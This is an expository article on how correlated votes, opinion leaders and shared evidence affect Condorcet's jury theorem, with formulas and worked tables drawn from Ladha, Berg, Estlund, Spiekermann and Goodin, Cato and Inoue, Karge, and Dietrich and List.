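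Ladha and Miller (1996), in *Political Discourse, Factions, and the General Will*, connect correlated voting with the debate over Jean-Jacques Rousseau's "general will". Rousseau suggested in *The Social Contract* that citizens voting together can discover this will, an idea that critics dismissed as romantic or even mystical. In 1988 Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld defended it with Condorcet's theorem. Rousseau distrusted factions because a citizen who votes with a faction no longer contributes a separate opinion. Ladha's result supports part of this worry, since one dominant faction raises the average correlation, but it gives no reason to suppress factions that balance each other.

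The free-speech argument is incomplete because it holds competence fixed. Open debate may make voters better informed, but it may also expose them to persuasive falsehoods, and the theorem does not establish which effect is larger. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a similar difficulty with deliberation, which typically makes voters more competent but less independent. For a very large group, the guarantee depends only on (p−½)²/(ρp(1−p)). If discussion raises competence from 0.6 to 0.7, the correlation can become about four and a half times as large before the guarantee falls below its original level.

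### Interchangeable voters and de Finetti's theorem

Ladha's 1993 paper replaces the limit on correlation with an assumption of symmetry. Voters are interchangeable if the probability that a given set of voters, and no others, is right depends only on the size of the set. For example, the probability that only the first and third voters are right must equal the probability that only the second and fifth are. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this assumption can describe the beliefs of an observer who has no information that distinguishes the voters, even if the voters differ.

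In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about sequences with this symmetry. It implies that if the group could be extended without end and its voters remained interchangeable, the votes would have the same probabilities as in a lottery with two stages. The first stage picks a case accuracy θ between 0 and 1, which averages p over cases. In the second, each voter is right with probability θ, independently of the others. Ladha's model thus treats votes as independent once θ is fixed, and as correlated otherwise because all voters face the same θ.

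θ is the share of correct votes that an unlimited group would cast in the case at hand. A natural interpretation is that it reflects the quality of the evidence or the difficulty of the question. The opinion-leader model is the special case in which θ has only two possible values, one when the leader is right and one when the leader is wrong.

The representation makes correlation easy to calculate. Given θ, two voters are both right with probability θ². Over all cases they are both right with a probability equal to the average of θ², and subtracting p² gives the variance of θ. Hence

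ρ = variance of θ / (p(1−p)).

Interchangeable voters in an unlimited group are never negatively correlated, because a variance cannot be negative. Voters in a small group can be, as in Shapley and Grofman's example of three voters, one of them corrupted. Those three are interchangeable and have a correlation of −0.375, but the group could not grow indefinitely and keep that correlation.

Group accuracy is the average over cases of T(n, θ), the accuracy of n independent voters who are each right with probability θ. By Condorcet's theorem, the accuracy of a very large group is therefore

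P(θ > ½) + ½ · P(θ = ½).

In other words, a large majority is right about as often as the question is one that most voters get right.

Ladha proved that the majority beats a single voter if the distribution of θ meets any one of three conditions: it is symmetric with a single peak and an average above one half, it lies entirely above one half, or it is a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with an average above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann add the small correction that under the first two conditions the majority might only equal a single voter, as it does when everyone is always right.

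They also show that all three conditions are instances of a more general one, which requires that, for every distance ε, a case accuracy of ½ + ε be at least as probable as one of ½ − ε. This is enough because the majority's gain over a single voter in the first case equals its loss in the second. With eleven voters, for example, the majority is right with probability 0.753 when θ = 0.6, a gain of 0.153, and with probability 0.247 when θ = 0.4, a loss of 0.153. Majority voting therefore helps overall if the favourable case in each pair is at least as common as the unfavourable one, and more common in some pairs. The gains and losses are both larger in larger groups, so accuracy also rises with size.

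For instance, let θ be equally likely to take any value from 0.3 to 0.9, so that p = 0.6. The losses from values between 0.3 and 0.5 cancel the gains from values between 0.5 and 0.7. The Condorcet effect therefore comes entirely from values between 0.7 and 0.9, which have no counterparts below 0.3. Group accuracy is 0.630 for three voters and approaches 0.667 in very large groups. The majority is still more accurate than a single voter, although the correlation is 0.125, more than four times the limit of 0.028.

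The opinion-leader model with p = 0.6 and π = 0.3 fails the general condition. Its case accuracies are 0.72 and 0.42, and there is no case at 0.58 to match the lower one. This is why accuracy in that model falls once the group has more than 15 voters. A majority is still more accurate than a single voter at every finite group size above one, so the conditions of the 1993 paper are also sufficient but not necessary.

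### Urn models of dependent jurors

Sven Berg's *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors* (1993) appeared in the same volume of *Social Choice and Welfare* as Ladha's 1993 paper. Berg represented a jury's votes as draws from an urn. Suppose the urn holds three white balls, for correct votes, and two black balls, for incorrect ones. If each juror draws a ball and puts it back, the votes are independent with p = 0.6. Changing what happens after each draw makes the votes dependent.

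In a Pólya urn, each juror returns the ball they drew and adds another of the same colour. If the first juror is right, the second draws from four white balls and two black ones and is right with probability 0.667. If the first is wrong, the second is right with probability 0.5. Averaged over both cases, the second juror's competence is still 0.6, as is every later juror's, but the votes now have a correlation of 1/6. After two wrong votes, the third juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Kaniovski describes this as a possible lock-in on the incorrect option.

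The order in which the jurors vote does not affect the probability of any combination of votes, so the jurors are interchangeable and de Finetti's theorem applies. The proportion of white balls approaches a value θ, which follows a beta distribution. In this urn, θ is below one half with probability 5/16, so group accuracy approaches 11/16, or 0.688, as the number of jurors grows.

If jurors keep the balls they draw, the votes follow a hypergeometric distribution and are negatively correlated. A correct vote leaves fewer white balls, so the next juror is less likely to be right. Three jurors drawing from the same urn have a correlation of −0.25 and a group accuracy of 0.7, compared with 0.648 under independence. If five jurors draw all five balls, the majority is certain to be right, since three of the balls are white. This model describes a committee chosen at random from a limited population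 in which a fixed number of people hold the correct view.

Ladha's third paper, *Information Pooling Through Majority-Rule Voting*, began as Ladha (1991) and appeared in a journal in 1995. It covers models based on the hypergeometric, Pólya and normal distributions. In each, majority rule becomes less effective as correlation rises. According to Pivato, Berg and Ladha's work shows that large groups become nearly infallible in the hypergeometric model but not in the Pólya model, where a group is still more reliable than an individual.

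The table gives results for Pólya urns with p = 0.6. Starting with fewer balls, or adding more after each draw, raises the correlation. The last column shows the accuracy that the 1992 theorem guarantees for a very large group with the same correlation.

| White and black balls at the start | Balls added per draw | ρ | Accuracy of 3 voters | Accuracy of a very large group | Guarantee from the 1992 theorem |
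|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.648 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.647 | 0.978 | 0.81 |
| 12 and 8 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.642 | 0.820 | 0.47 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.636 | 0.746 | 0.31 |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.629 | 0.688 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 2 | 2 | 0.286 | 0.619 | 0.646 | 0.13 |

Correlation hardly affects committees of three, but large groups lose most of their advantage as it rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The loss is gradual, unlike in the leader model, where cases fall into two sharply different kinds. In the Pólya urn model, accuracy varies smoothly from case to case across the whole range, so with a little more correlation it falls below one half in only a few more cases.

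If the vote share instead follows a normal distribution, group accuracy depends on how many standard deviations p lies above 0.5. In a very large group with p = 0.6 and ρ = 1/6, the standard deviation of the share is 0.2, so p lies half a standard deviation above 0.5. The majority is then right with probability 0.69, almost the same as in the urn.

Dietrich and Spiekermann object that many models of this period choose a distribution for its mathematical convenience, without explaining what makes the votes dependent. They also find it implausible that so many of the models still make large groups infallible, and name a proposition in Ladha's 1995 paper as a notable exception. The first objection applies to the figures in the table. An urn with 12 white and 8 black balls gives a large electorate an accuracy of 0.82, but a competence of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.048 are not enough to show that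 voters behave like draws from that urn. If the correlation came from an equally competent opinion leader instead, the accuracy would be 0.6.

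## Following a leader who knows more or less than the voters (1994 onward)

In the models of the 1980s, the opinion leader is as competent as the voters, so copying the leader never makes an individual vote more accurate. In practice, people usually follow someone because they think that person knows more. If they are right, copying helps the majority by making each vote more accurate, but harms it by making the votes less independent.

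### The dispute over common influences

In 1989, the philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron replied to Grofman and Feld's 1988 defence of Rousseau. One point in dispute was how much contact voters can have before their votes stop being independent. Estlund (1994) sets out the positions in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Grofman and Feld required voters to reach their choices "without group deliberation". Waldron thought that independence fails only if one voter supports an option just because another voter does. In his view, earlier influences on the voters' abilities did not undermine independence.

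Neither rule matches what the theorem requires. Grofman and Feld's rule is too strict, because a discussion that teaches jurors to read a medical report need not make them err on the same cases. Waldron's is too lenient, because it leaves out shared sources such as a misleading witness.

Estlund argued that a common influence does not necessarily make votes depend on each other, because two events can each depend on a third and still be independent. For example, the event that both A and B happen depends on A and on B, even when A and B are independent. But this event is a result of A and B, whereas a leader is a cause of the votes, and common causes usually make their effects correlated. Estlund therefore needed an example with an actual leader.

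### Estlund's example

His leader does not vote and is right with probability 0.8. Two voters are each right with probability 0.6, and each agrees with the leader 60 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability of every outcome.

| | Both voters right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

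Both voters are right with probability 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36, which is 0.6², so learning that one is right does not change the probability that the other is. Yet both follow the leader to some extent, since voters with this competence who ignored the leader would agree with the leader only 56 per cent of the time. Estlund compares them with voters who ignore the leader and are right with probability 0.55, so deference has raised each voter's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.6 while leaving the two votes independent.

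Fidelity, Estlund's term for agreement with the leader, includes the occasions when a voter reaches the leader's view unaided, whereas influence, measured by π, includes only copying. In Owen's 1983 example, where everyone has competence 0.6 and π = 0.2, fidelity is 0.616. Owen had subtitled his theorem "Think for Yourself, John", and Estlund objected that this advice does not follow, because some ways of deferring do no harm.

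His general rule assumes that competence, fidelity and the leader's accuracy are all at least one half. Under that assumption, deference does not itself violate independence if the voters' competence is at least as high as their fidelity. Two independent voters with competence z are both right or both wrong with probability z² + (1−z)². Two voters who each agree with the leader with probability y, independently of each other, vote alike with probability y² + (1−y)². If y is no larger than z, their fidelity therefore accounts for no more agreement than their competence already implies.

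Blind deference meets this condition only in special cases, such as when the leader is infallible. Suppose a newspaper is right 70 per cent of the time, and a reader votes with its editorials on seven votes out of ten, chosen at random, and against them on the other three. The reader is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is below the fidelity of 0.7. To reach 0.7, the reader needs some ability to tell when the newspaper is likely to be wrong, perhaps by knowing which subjects it tends to get wrong. Estlund describes this as adding wisdom to the leader's.

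### Where the argument fails

In this argument, votes are independent over all cases taken together, both those where the leader is right and those where the leader is wrong, rather than conditional on the leader's choice. In the opinion-leader model, votes are independent once the leader's choice is fixed, but correlated over all cases.

Within each row of Estlund's table, the votes are far from independent. When the leader is wrong, the two voters are always right together or wrong together. When the leader is right, they are both right with probability 0.325, less than the 0.391 that independence would give. This negative dependence cancels the positive dependence in the other row, so the votes are independent overall. Estlund thought such a balance hard to explain in real voting, so he offered a second set of probabilities in which, he said, the votes are independent within each row too.

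The second example does not quite work. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.5, but both are right with probability 0.2375, not the 0.25 that independence requires. Changing the numbers would not fix this. If voters are right with probability 0.625 under a right leader and 0.5 under a wrong one, independence within each row produces an overall covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.625 − 0.5)² = 0.0025. The covariance is zero only if voters are equally accurate whether the leader is right or wrong, and then they agree with the leader no more often than they would by chance.

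A covariance of 0.0025 is tiny for two voters, but it prevents the example from extending to a large electorate. Let r be the correlation between a voter being right and the leader being right. If n votes are uncorrelated with each other, the number of correct votes has a correlation of r√n with the leader being right. No correlation can exceed 1, so n can be at most 1/r². In Estlund's example r is about 0.102, so with more than 96 voters, some of the votes must be correlated.

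The same reasoning applies to votes that are already correlated, so their effective number can never exceed 1/r². When voters blindly copy a leader who is as competent as they are, r equals π, and the effective number of votes approaches exactly 1/π² as the group grows. Blind copying therefore creates no more correlation than a large group must have if its members' accuracy is tied that closely to the leader's. Wise followers may be more accurate, but the same limit applies to them.

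Estlund concluded that 10,000 voters in 20 factions, each with its own leader, could count as at least 9,980 independent voters. Each leader would have 499 followers, so r could be at most 0.045. With the accuracies in his example, followers would then agree with their leader less than two percentage points more often than by chance, so the groups would hardly be factions.

The argument still holds for small committees. If following the leader as he describes raised the competence of eleven voters from 0.55 to 0.6 and left their votes independent, group accuracy would rise from 0.633 to 0.753. The argument also holds for a leader who is never wrong, because such a leader cannot cause shared errors. If voters copy this leader one time in five and otherwise judge with competence 0.55, each is right with probability 0.64, independently of the others.

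Later work is less optimistic about independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the assumption "notoriously violated". *Independent opinions?* (2013) distinguishes four notions of independence and identifies the causal networks under which each holds.

### A leader with a different accuracy

Spiekermann and Goodin (2011), in *Courts of Many Minds*, return to blind copying but let the leader know more or less than the voters. They examine the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's claim that several approaches to interpreting a constitution rely on the wisdom of many minds, and discuss opinion leaders in relation to the approach that appeals to public opinion. They discuss leaders again in chapter 11 of their 2018 book, *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy*.

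Write q for the probability that the leader is right, and let p now refer to the voters' private judgement. A vote is right with probability πq + (1−π)p, a weighted average of the two accuracies. The case accuracies are the same as before, because they already take the leader's choice as given. Only the weights change:

group accuracy = q · T(n, p + π(1−p)) + (1−q) · T(n, p(1−π)).

The influence threshold is still 1 − 1/(2p), since q does not affect whether voters can outvote a leader who is wrong. Above this threshold, the accuracy of a large group tends to q instead of p.

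Subtracting the accuracy of a single vote from q gives the Condorcet effect in a very large group above the threshold:

q − (πq + (1−π)p) = (1−π)(q−p).

This is positive if the leader is more accurate than the voters' private judgement and negative if less accurate. It was zero in the models of the 1980s, where q and p were equal. A majority can therefore be less accurate than a single member, even though every member is right more often than not.

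The table gives one example of each kind. The good leader is right with probability 0.8, and voters with a private accuracy of 0.55 copy this leader with probability 0.2. The poor leader is right with probability 0.55, and voters with a private accuracy of 0.6 copy this leader with probability 0.3. Both levels of influence are above their thresholds, which are 0.091 for the good leader and 0.167 for the poor one.

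| Voters | Good leader (p = 0.55) | No leader (p = 0.55) | Poor leader (p = 0.6) | No leader (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.575 | 0.616 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.735 | 0.633 | 0.650 | 0.753 |
| 51 | 0.823 | 0.764 | 0.606 | 0.926 |
| 101 | 0.821 | 0.844 | 0.574 | 0.979 |
| limit | 0.800 | 1 | 0.550 | 1 |

The good leader helps groups of up to about 85 voters. Each voter's private accuracy is only 0.55, so even a few dozen voters gain more from better individual votes than they lose from shared errors. With the leader, the group's accuracy peaks at 0.825 with 67 voters and then declines towards 0.8. Groups of more than about 85 would do better without the leader because their independent errors would cancel out, even though listening to the leader still makes each voter five percentage points more accurate.

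The poor leader lowers the accuracy of groups of every size. A committee can still be more accurate than its individual members, and its accuracy peaks at 65.0 per cent with 13 voters. But from 79 voters onwards the majority is right less often than a single voter, which reverses the Condorcet effect. In a very large group the majority is right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for each member.

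The correlation between votes is small in both examples. Karge shows that the covariance between two votes is π²q(1−q), whatever the voters' own competence. This gives a correlation of about 0.027 with the good leader and 0.092 with the poor one. Although votes are almost uncorrelated under the good leader, a majority of millions of voters is still wrong one time in five.

### Several leaders

According to Karge and colleagues, Spiekermann and Goodin also argue that a group with several leaders is more accurate than a group with one. This can hold even if all the leaders are poor judges. In a very large electorate with three equal blocs, p = 0.6 and π = 0.3, a direct majority fails, as before, only if all three leaders are wrong. If the leaders judge independently with accuracy 0.55, group accuracy is 1 − 0.45³ = 0.909, compared with 0.55 under a single leader.

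The improvement depends on the leaders making different mistakes. Karge and colleagues use a single leader in their own model because they want guarantees that hold in the worst case, where all leaders always agree. For example, three newspapers that print the same agency report may amount to one leader.

### Are better leaders worse for the group?

In *Are good leaders truly good?* (2022, published in the journal *Analysis* in 2023), Cato and Inoue add that voters are likely to follow a leader more often if they think the leader is reliable. They conclude that a good leader may therefore be bad for a democracy, and that a bad leader may be good for it.

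In their simplest model, voters know both p and q and combine the evidence by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities. A voter whose own view conflicts with the leader's should give that view a probability of

p(1−q) / (p(1−q) + q(1−p)).

With p = 0.55 and q = 0.8, this is 0.11/0.47, or about 0.23, so the voter sides with the leader. Everyone else does the same, and the group is right with probability 0.8 whatever its size. If q is even slightly below p, everyone ignores the leader and Condorcet's theorem applies. Without a leader, voters with a private accuracy of 0.55 would be right by majority more than 80% of the time once there were 71 of them, so in groups at least that large, following the leader makes the group less accurate.

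Cato and Inoue accept that real voters do not switch so abruptly, and in a second model the leader's influence rises gradually with accuracy. They compare the good leader in the table above with one who is right with probability 0.6 and whom voters copy one time in twenty. Groups of up to about 95 voters do better with the more accurate leader. With 1,001 voters, the group is right with probability 0.97 under the less accurate leader and 0.80 under the more accurate one.

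The less accurate leader contributes nothing to this success, since the 1,001 voters would be right with probability 0.999 without any leader. If influence is held fixed, a more accurate leader always makes the group more accurate, because the group is more likely to be right when its leader is right. The paradox therefore comes entirely from the assumption about how quickly influence grows with accuracy, and Cato and Inoue choose their values for illustration, not from measurements. Their conclusion also requires influence to cross the threshold. They compare two leaders below it, one with accuracy 0.6 and influence 0.05 and the other with accuracy 0.7 and influence 0.07. Group accuracy approaches 1 with either leader as the group grows. By the formula, the more accurate leader is preferable in groups of up to about 185 voters, although Cato and Inoue put the figure at 139.

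The result also depends on voters being alike. Suppose four fifths of a large electorate have a private accuracy of 0.7, the rest have 0.55, and the leader is right with probability 0.65. If everyone applies Bayes' theorem, only the weaker fifth follows the leader. When the leader is wrong, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the votes are still correct, so the majority is almost always right. The leader raises the weaker voters' accuracy from 0.55 to 0.65 without deciding the outcome.

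Cato and Inoue also assume that voters are sincere, meaning each votes for the option that seems more likely to be correct. A voter who cares about the group's decision might instead vote on private information even when the leader's opinion outweighs it, because the group already has the leader's opinion and needs the private information. Game theorists have studied this kind of strategic voting, and experiments have tested it.

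Adding more leaders weakens the paradox without removing it. If everyone hears three independent leaders who are each right with probability 0.8, Bayesian voters with a private accuracy of 0.55 vote with the majority of the leaders. The group is then exactly as accurate as a majority vote among the three leaders, which is 0.896 whatever the group's size. If each leader is instead heard by a different third of a very large electorate, with influence 0.2, the majority is wrong only when all three leaders are wrong, and its accuracy is 0.992.

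### Many options and unequal voters

Real groups often choose among more than two options, and their members differ in ability. Karge and colleagues showed that the threshold for such groups is Δp/(Δp+1), where Δp is again the average lead of the correct option. Some voters may be unreliable or even malicious, as long as the average lead is positive, but private judgements must still be independent.

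The proof compares the correct option with one wrong option at a time. Each voter adds 1 to the correct option's lead by approving only that option, subtracts 1 by approving only the wrong one, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged. If the leader approves the correct option, the expected lead per voter is at least Δp(1−π), even if the leader approves the wrong option too. If the leader approves only the wrong option, the expected lead falls to Δp(1−π) − π, which is positive exactly when influence is below the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall from its average, then bounds the probability that the wrong option catches up. Adding these probabilities over all m−1 wrong options gives

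group accuracy ≥ 1 − (m−1) · [q · e^(−½nΔp²(1−π)²) + (1−q) · e^(−½n(Δp(1−π)−π)²)].

With 100 voters, 20 options, Δp = 0.4, π = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 0.85.

More options do not necessarily make a group more vulnerable to a leader. If voters choose among ten options, are right 30 per cent of the time, and spread their errors evenly, each wrong option gets about 7.8 per cent of the votes. The correct option's lead over each wrong one is then 0.222, and the threshold is 0.182. This is slightly higher than the threshold of 0.167 for voters who choose between two options and are right 60 per cent of the time. Although the voters with ten options make more errors, those errors are split among nine options instead of all supporting one. If most errors went to one tempting wrong answer, the lead and the threshold would both shrink.

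To test the guarantee, Karge and colleagues simulated votes between two options and searched for the smallest group that reached an accuracy of 0.9. The formula's group sizes were conservative, usually 4 to 10 times as large as the smallest group found in the simulations and occasionally 20 times as large.

### Diversity against ability

Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, uses this guarantee to ask whether a group should recruit more able members or members who follow the leader less. The title refers to Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the most able ones. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the theorem to defend democracy, while critics have questioned its mathematics. Karge defines ability and diversity narrowly to suit voting, so that a more able group has a higher Δp and a more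 diverse group has a lower π.

Suppose that one group raises Δp by λ and another of the same size lowers π by ε. When the leader is wrong, the first group's expected lead rises by λ(1−π) and the second's by ε(1+Δp). According to Karge, diversity wins if

ε ≥ λ(1−π) / (1+Δp).

With Δp = 0.5 and π = 0.2, lowering influence by 0.053 helps as much as raising the lead by 0.1. Increasing diversity by lowering influence has the larger effect per unit because each voter who stops copying a wrong leader removes a vote for the wrong option and may add one for the correct option.

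This condition compares guaranteed minimums and considers only cases in which the leader is wrong. When the leader is right, copying helps, and the abler group keeps an advantage. For example, three voters choose between two options, with the values just given and a leader who is right with probability 0.6. At Karge's threshold, where the two groups should be equally good, the abler group is right with probability 0.841 and the more diverse group with probability 0.812. The difference disappears in large groups, where the majority almost never fails when the leader is right.

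Karge also applies the guarantee to an objection to modelling votes as independent coin tosses. In 2020 the philosopher Zach Barnett pointed out that if each of 500,000 voters favours one candidate with probability 0.505, the other has less than one chance in a trillion of winning, although real elections are often close. Karge adds a leader whom each voter copies one time in a hundred, and calculates that the favourite is then guaranteed only a 0.506 chance of winning. The guarantee does not strictly apply, because an influence of 0.01 is just above the threshold of 0.0099. The exact formula for a leader with accuracy 0.505 gives the favourite a probability of about 0.74. This still supports Karge's reply, since this small amount of copying raises the underdog's chances from almost zero to about one in four.

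## Shared evidence puts a ceiling on accuracy (2004 to 2013)

Voters can make the same mistakes without following a leader or even talking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government in late 2007, when the American housing market was starting to fall. The government asks a panel of economic advisers whether a recession is imminent and adopts the majority view. It prevents the advisers from communicating, so none can copy another. If Condorcet's theorem applied, the government could become almost certain of the right answer by hiring enough advisers.

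### Common causes

The advisers' votes are still linked in at least three ways. The advisers read the same published figures, and if these make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will predict growth. They interpret the figures with the same theories, which may understate how strongly the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure lenders against unpaid debts) are correlated. The weather can also link their votes if it gives them all headaches. Philosophers call a shared influence like these a common cause. A private cause, such as one adviser's bad night's sleep, influences only one vote.

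Advisers who rely on the same published figures tend to be wrong together, like jurors who have heard the same misleading witness. If ten advisers wrongly predict growth, the figures are probably misleading, and the eleventh is likely to be wrong too.

In 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle that correlated events that don't affect one another have common causes, and that they are independent once those causes are fixed. For example, someone who already knew the figures, the theories and the weather would learn nothing about the eleventh adviser from the other ten.

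### One body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, apply this principle to criminal trials. In the classical model, each vote responds directly to the facts:

guilt or innocence → votes.

This would suit a jury whose members each examined the crime scene from a different angle and found a separate clue, with a new clue for every juror added. But real jurors see the same evidence, and the law usually forbids them to use any other. Dietrich and List therefore add a step:

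guilt or innocence → evidence → votes.

The evidence includes everything the jury sees and hears, from witness statements to the defendant's smile. Guilt or innocence affects the votes only through the evidence, and once the evidence is fixed, the jurors interpret it independently.

The model compares jurors with an ideal observer, who does not know whether the defendant is guilty but interprets the evidence as well as possible. Evidence is misleading if even this observer would choose the wrong verdict, for instance because the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Each juror's probability of agreeing with the observer is above one half, perhaps 0.95 if the evidence is overwhelming or 0.55 if it is confusing.

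As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, because jurors' individual errors of interpretation cancel out. The majority will still usually be wrong when the evidence is misleading, so group accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose that the evidence is misleading in one case in ten, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and that each juror agrees with the ideal observer with probability 0.7. Case accuracy is then 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading, since a juror who misreads misleading evidence reaches the right verdict by accident. Each juror's competence is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the correlation between votes is about 0.064. With T(n, x) again standing for the accuracy of n independent voters who are each right with probability x,

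group accuracy = 0.9 · T(n, 0.7) + 0.1 · T(n, 0.3).

| Jurors | Shared evidence | Independent jurors with p = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 0.727 | 0.732 |
| 11 | 0.837 | 0.868 |
| 51 | 0.899 | 0.991 |
| limit | 0.900 | 1 |

A jury of three loses about half a percentage point of accuracy by sharing its evidence. With 51 jurors, the majority is almost at its ceiling of 0.9, and a million more would add about a tenth of a percentage point. More skilled jurors would reach the ceiling in smaller numbers but would not raise it. If each agreed with the ideal observer with probability 0.95, a single juror would be right with probability 0.86, but the limit would still be 0.9.

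The same figures describe voters who copy a leader of accuracy 0.9 four times in ten and otherwise toss a coin. The influence threshold, 1 − 1/(2p), is zero when private judgement is no better than a coin toss, because private votes then cannot outvote a mistaken leader. This explains why shared evidence has no safe level of influence. A large group can still be almost always right if a leader's influence is below the threshold, but any chance of misleading evidence lowers the jury's maximum accuracy by the same amount. Dietrich and List say that in earlier models, dependence usually slowed the approach to certainty without changing the limit. That is true of leaders below the threshold, but Owen's 1983 example already had a lower limit.

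### What a unanimous verdict proves

The ceiling also limits how much a verdict can prove. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial and all eleven jurors vote to convict. If the jurors were independent and had a competence of 0.66, the odds of guilt would be about 1,500 to 1. In the example with shared evidence, they are only about 9 to 1. Adding more jurors who vote to convict would not improve these odds, because their votes could only confirm that the evidence points to guilt, and it does so nine times as often for guilty defendants as for innocent ones. In a very large jury, a 70 per cent majority for conviction is as informative as unanimity, since it reveals the ideal observer's opinion equally well.

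Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 0.9, so a court that convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95 could never convict in this example, however large the jury or its majority. The result depends on how often evidence incriminates innocent people. If it did so in one innocent case in fifty, a large jury's vote to convict would raise the odds to 45 to 1, a probability of about 0.98.

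The result also depends on the ideal observer's standard of proof. The working-paper version by Dietrich and List (2002), *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, suggests an observer who votes to convict only when the probability of guilt, given the evidence, is high enough. If the court uses the same standard, a large jury's vote to convict always meets it, because the vote shows that the evidence was strong enough for the ideal observer. A conviction may not meet the court's standard if the observer applies a lower one, for example by choosing whichever verdict is more likely. But a stricter standard for the observer makes the evidence "misleading" more often when the defendant is guilty, because weak evidence of guilt then leads to an acquittal.

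### Independence against competence

Votes are independent once their common causes are fixed, but Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that trying to save Condorcet's theorem by applying it to one case at a time only moves the difficulty from one premise to the other. He defines a decision problem as a correct answer together with the circumstances in which voters look for it, and he identifies those circumstances with all the common causes of the votes.

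Independence is a reasonable assumption for a single fixed problem. But competence must then mean that voters are more likely to be right than wrong on that problem, even if its chief witness is lying. On some problems they are not, and an observer usually cannot tell which, because that requires knowing whether the evidence is misleading, which may be even harder to discover than the correct answer.

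If the problem is instead drawn at random from a broad class, such as all criminal trials, competence is plausible. Most trials do not have misleading evidence, and people who noticed that they were usually wrong about yes-or-no questions could improve by reversing their answers. But the circumstances vary from one problem to the next, so votes are correlated. A common defence of Condorcet's theorem justifies competence by considering many cases and independence by considering only one. According to Dietrich, each argument is sound by itself, but the two use different probabilities, so they cannot support the same theorem.

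Dietrich and Spiekermann show what can happen if voters are independent on each problem but competent only on average. Suppose that each voter is right with probability 0.99 on easy problems and 0.49 on difficult ones, and that half of all problems are of each type. Each voter's overall competence is then 0.74. A majority of three is right with probability 0.742, but this falls to about 0.71 for 101 voters and 0.51 for 10,001, so a single voter is more accurate than a majority of thousands. Accuracy falls because voters are slightly worse than a coin toss on difficult problems, which makes a large enough majority almost certain to get those problems wrong.

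### Tendency to competence

The 2013 theorem keeps independence for each problem and replaces the assumption about competence. All voters have the same case accuracy θ on a given problem, but θ varies between problems and may be below one half. The new premise, called tendency to competence, is the general condition that covers Ladha's three: for every positive x, a case accuracy of 0.5 + x is at least as likely as one of 0.5 − x. Group accuracy then rises with group size, apart from special cases in which it stays constant, and tends to the same limit as for Ladha's interchangeable voters:

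P(θ > ½) + ½ · P(θ = ½).

The first term is the probability of an easy problem, and the second covers problems on which voters do no better than a coin toss. The limit is therefore below 1 unless every problem is easy. If the advisers find 80 per cent of problems easy and 20 per cent difficult, no panel can be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

For Ladha's voters, θ came from de Finetti's representation. Here it has a causal meaning, because it measures how much the circumstances help voters find the answer.

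Unlike the jury model of 2004, the theorem does not require voters to agree with an ideal observer more often than not, so the ceiling can be below 1 even when the available facts settle the answer. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that mathematicians voting on a conjecture may be wrong even though logic determines whether it is true. A subtle flaw in a published proof might mislead most of them.

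Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate their premise with a distribution in which θ has six possible values:

| x | Probability that θ = 0.5 + x | Probability that θ = 0.5 − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Each probability in the middle column is at least as large as the one beside it, so the premise holds. A single voter is right with probability 0.57, a majority vote among eleven with probability 0.612, and a majority vote among 101 with probability 0.647. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches 0.65, the sum of the middle column.

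### Why the premise compares equal distances

The proof applies the increment formula for two extra voters to each case accuracy. Adding two voters to a group of 2m+1 changes its accuracy on a given problem by (2θ−1) · C(2m+1, m+1) · (θ(1−θ))^(m+1). If θ = ½ + x, then 2θ−1 equals 2x, and if θ = ½ − x, it equals −2x. The product θ(1−θ) is ¼ − x² in both cases. The gain on one problem is therefore exactly as large as the loss on the other, whatever the size of the group. Averaged over all problems, the change in group accuracy is

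C(2m+1, m+1) · Σ 2x · [P(θ = ½ + x) − P(θ = ½ − x)] · (¼ − x²)^(m+1),

where the sum runs over all positive values of x. Tendency to competence means that no bracket is negative, so adding voters can never make the group less accurate.

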